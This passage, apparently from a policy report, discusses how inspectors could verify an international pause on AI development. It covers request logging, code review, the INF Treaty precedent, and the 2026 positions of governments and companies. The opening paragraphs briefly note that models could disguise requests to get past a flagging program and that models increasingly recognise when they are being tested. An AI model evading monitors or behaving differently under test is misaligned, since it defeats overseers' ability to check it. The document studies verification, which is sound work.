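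Inspectors could partly check whether a known company was observing a waiting period if the company kept the new model on a few clusters and recorded every request to it. A program would flag requests that looked like capabilities research, and inspectors would read those and a random sample of the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This could help inspectors find out whether the company had left anything out of its records.

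Reading a random sample of requests is a poor way to catch rare violations. If inspectors read 300 requests out of a million and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent break the rule. But 1 per cent is 10,000 requests, which could be enough for a valuable discovery. The flagging program therefore has to be good at catching violations, and Scher warns that people or models could disguise their requests to get past it.

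Another of Scher's 28 methods is to review the code for every large training run and look for new techniques. Someone might develop a technique on a few hidden chips, but they would have to reveal it to use it on a monitored cluster. This is a promising way to enforce a ban on all capabilities research, especially since some ideas can be shown to work only in large models. It helps less with a rule that restricts only AI's part in the research, because reviewers can't tell from the code whether a person or a model had the idea.

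Inspectors could also test models for improvements that nobody can explain, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher suggests having AI check a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets and intrude less on employees than software that monitors their computers. Both sides would still have to trust the AI doing the checking.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, of whom 14 ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk. They doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One said that a more concrete line would be further from the abstract danger it was meant to prevent. A waiting period has the same weakness, because inspectors can check which model someone used on which day but learn little from this about how dangerous the research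 was.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex technology. The treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited to check the lists. By mid-1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's supervision.

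Inspectors could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The factory at Votkinsk in Russia still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to check what was in the canisters leaving the factory. Votkinsk is the closest parallel to AI, because permitted and forbidden AI work also look alike from outside. But a missile stayed the same after it was scanned, whereas a developer can switch a chip to forbidden work a minute after the inspectors leave.

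The treaty was also easier to verify because it allowed no missiles, so a single banned missile was a violation wherever anyone saw it. A complete stop on large training runs would be easier to verify than a limit on them, for a similar reason.

The Fudan researchers object that arms control covers stable technology, while AI would go through several generations during the negotiations. This objection applies well to a treaty that permanently fixes one compute limit, but less well to one that lets a technical body adjust the limit. Talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took six years, from 1981 to 1987, not the decades that Anthropic mentions, but they drew on the experience of earlier agreements.

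The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and no inspectors had the right to investigate. The United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. An AI agreement that left out a capable developer, or let its inspections lapse, could face the same problems.

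### Where governments and companies stand

No government had committed to a pause by early December 2026, and the White House openly opposed one. In *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Trump dismissed the September appeal by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, saying that whoever wins with AI wins. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more cautious.

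The administration does want some internal controls. At the end of September, Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that he called morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and signers discussed on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of this limits how fast the companies develop AI, but the auditors could be useful if a later agreement did.

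In September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and the newly elected Congress doesn't sit until January. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Ansari notes that this depends on the developers' continued cooperation and doesn't settle how anyone would verify compliance if a company resisted.

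In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted neither country to have illusions about their differences.

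These talks are a long way from inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. The Fudan researchers, who don't speak for the Chinese government, doubt that any major state will restrict itself voluntarily. They think a pause agreed only between companies could become a rhetorical weapon in the rivalry between states.

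Companies have moved further than governments. According to Fudan University, OpenAI said in early June that elected governments, not any one company, should set the pace of AI development. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". By September he was calling for a slowdown, and on 30 November OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, UA.News reports. Garekar counts leaders at Google among supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Musk backed the September appeal, although his company xAI was missing from the July letter by employees of AI companies. Meta's chief scientist signed that letter, and Meta joined the White House accord, but neither step commits the company to slow down.

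### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, says Anthropic compares frontier AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it. Fudan University reports his view that the company wants the government to protect its position and suppress cheaper open-source models. Leading companies do have an incentive to support a pause, since it would tend to keep them ahead. But a rule that covered only the largest training runs would restrict Anthropic and a few rivals while leaving start-ups alone.

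Stricter verification would strengthen this objection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of 16 or more H100s, which many universities and small companies could own. These institutions would find inspections and paperwork harder to afford than Anthropic would. A limit on training compute can leave small developers alone, but a limit on research probably can't.

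Governments could also abuse the powers. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. In June, the export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. The company disputed the government's reasons.

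A government that could shut down data centres would have an even stronger weapon against a company it disliked. Scher warns that some of his own methods could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research. Protecting whistleblowers or limiting the connections between chips gives officials little power of this kind. Remote off-switches and software that monitors employees give them far more, so an agreement should use them only if the gentler methods aren't enough.

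Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. It filed confidentially for its stock-market listing on 1 June, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion, and published its paper three days later. According to UA.News, the listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, and Amodei's essay on pacing followed 11 days after trading began. The Fudan researchers observe that the figures Anthropic uses as a warning also promote its technology to investors. They add that a company which reportedly helps America's National Security Agency with offensive hacking is poorly placed to call for a global pause.

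Gary Marcus called the June paper a "bait and switch". He doubted Anthropic's motive, and he argued that the paper's evidence concerned coding tools working under human supervision, which are very different from a system that improves itself. The second objection would be just as strong if Anthropic had no shares to sell. It is convincing against a claim that full recursive self-improvement has arrived, but the case for an option to pause doesn't depend on that claim.

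Doubts about Anthropic's motives matter when it asks people to believe figures they can't check, or to rely on its promise to pause. They don't affect the scores in a prisoner's dilemma or the size of data centre that a satellite can detect. Since November the company has also had public shareholders, who might lose money if it paused. This is another reason to insist on verification, because if the checks are good enough, even a company that cares only about its share price would lose by cheating.
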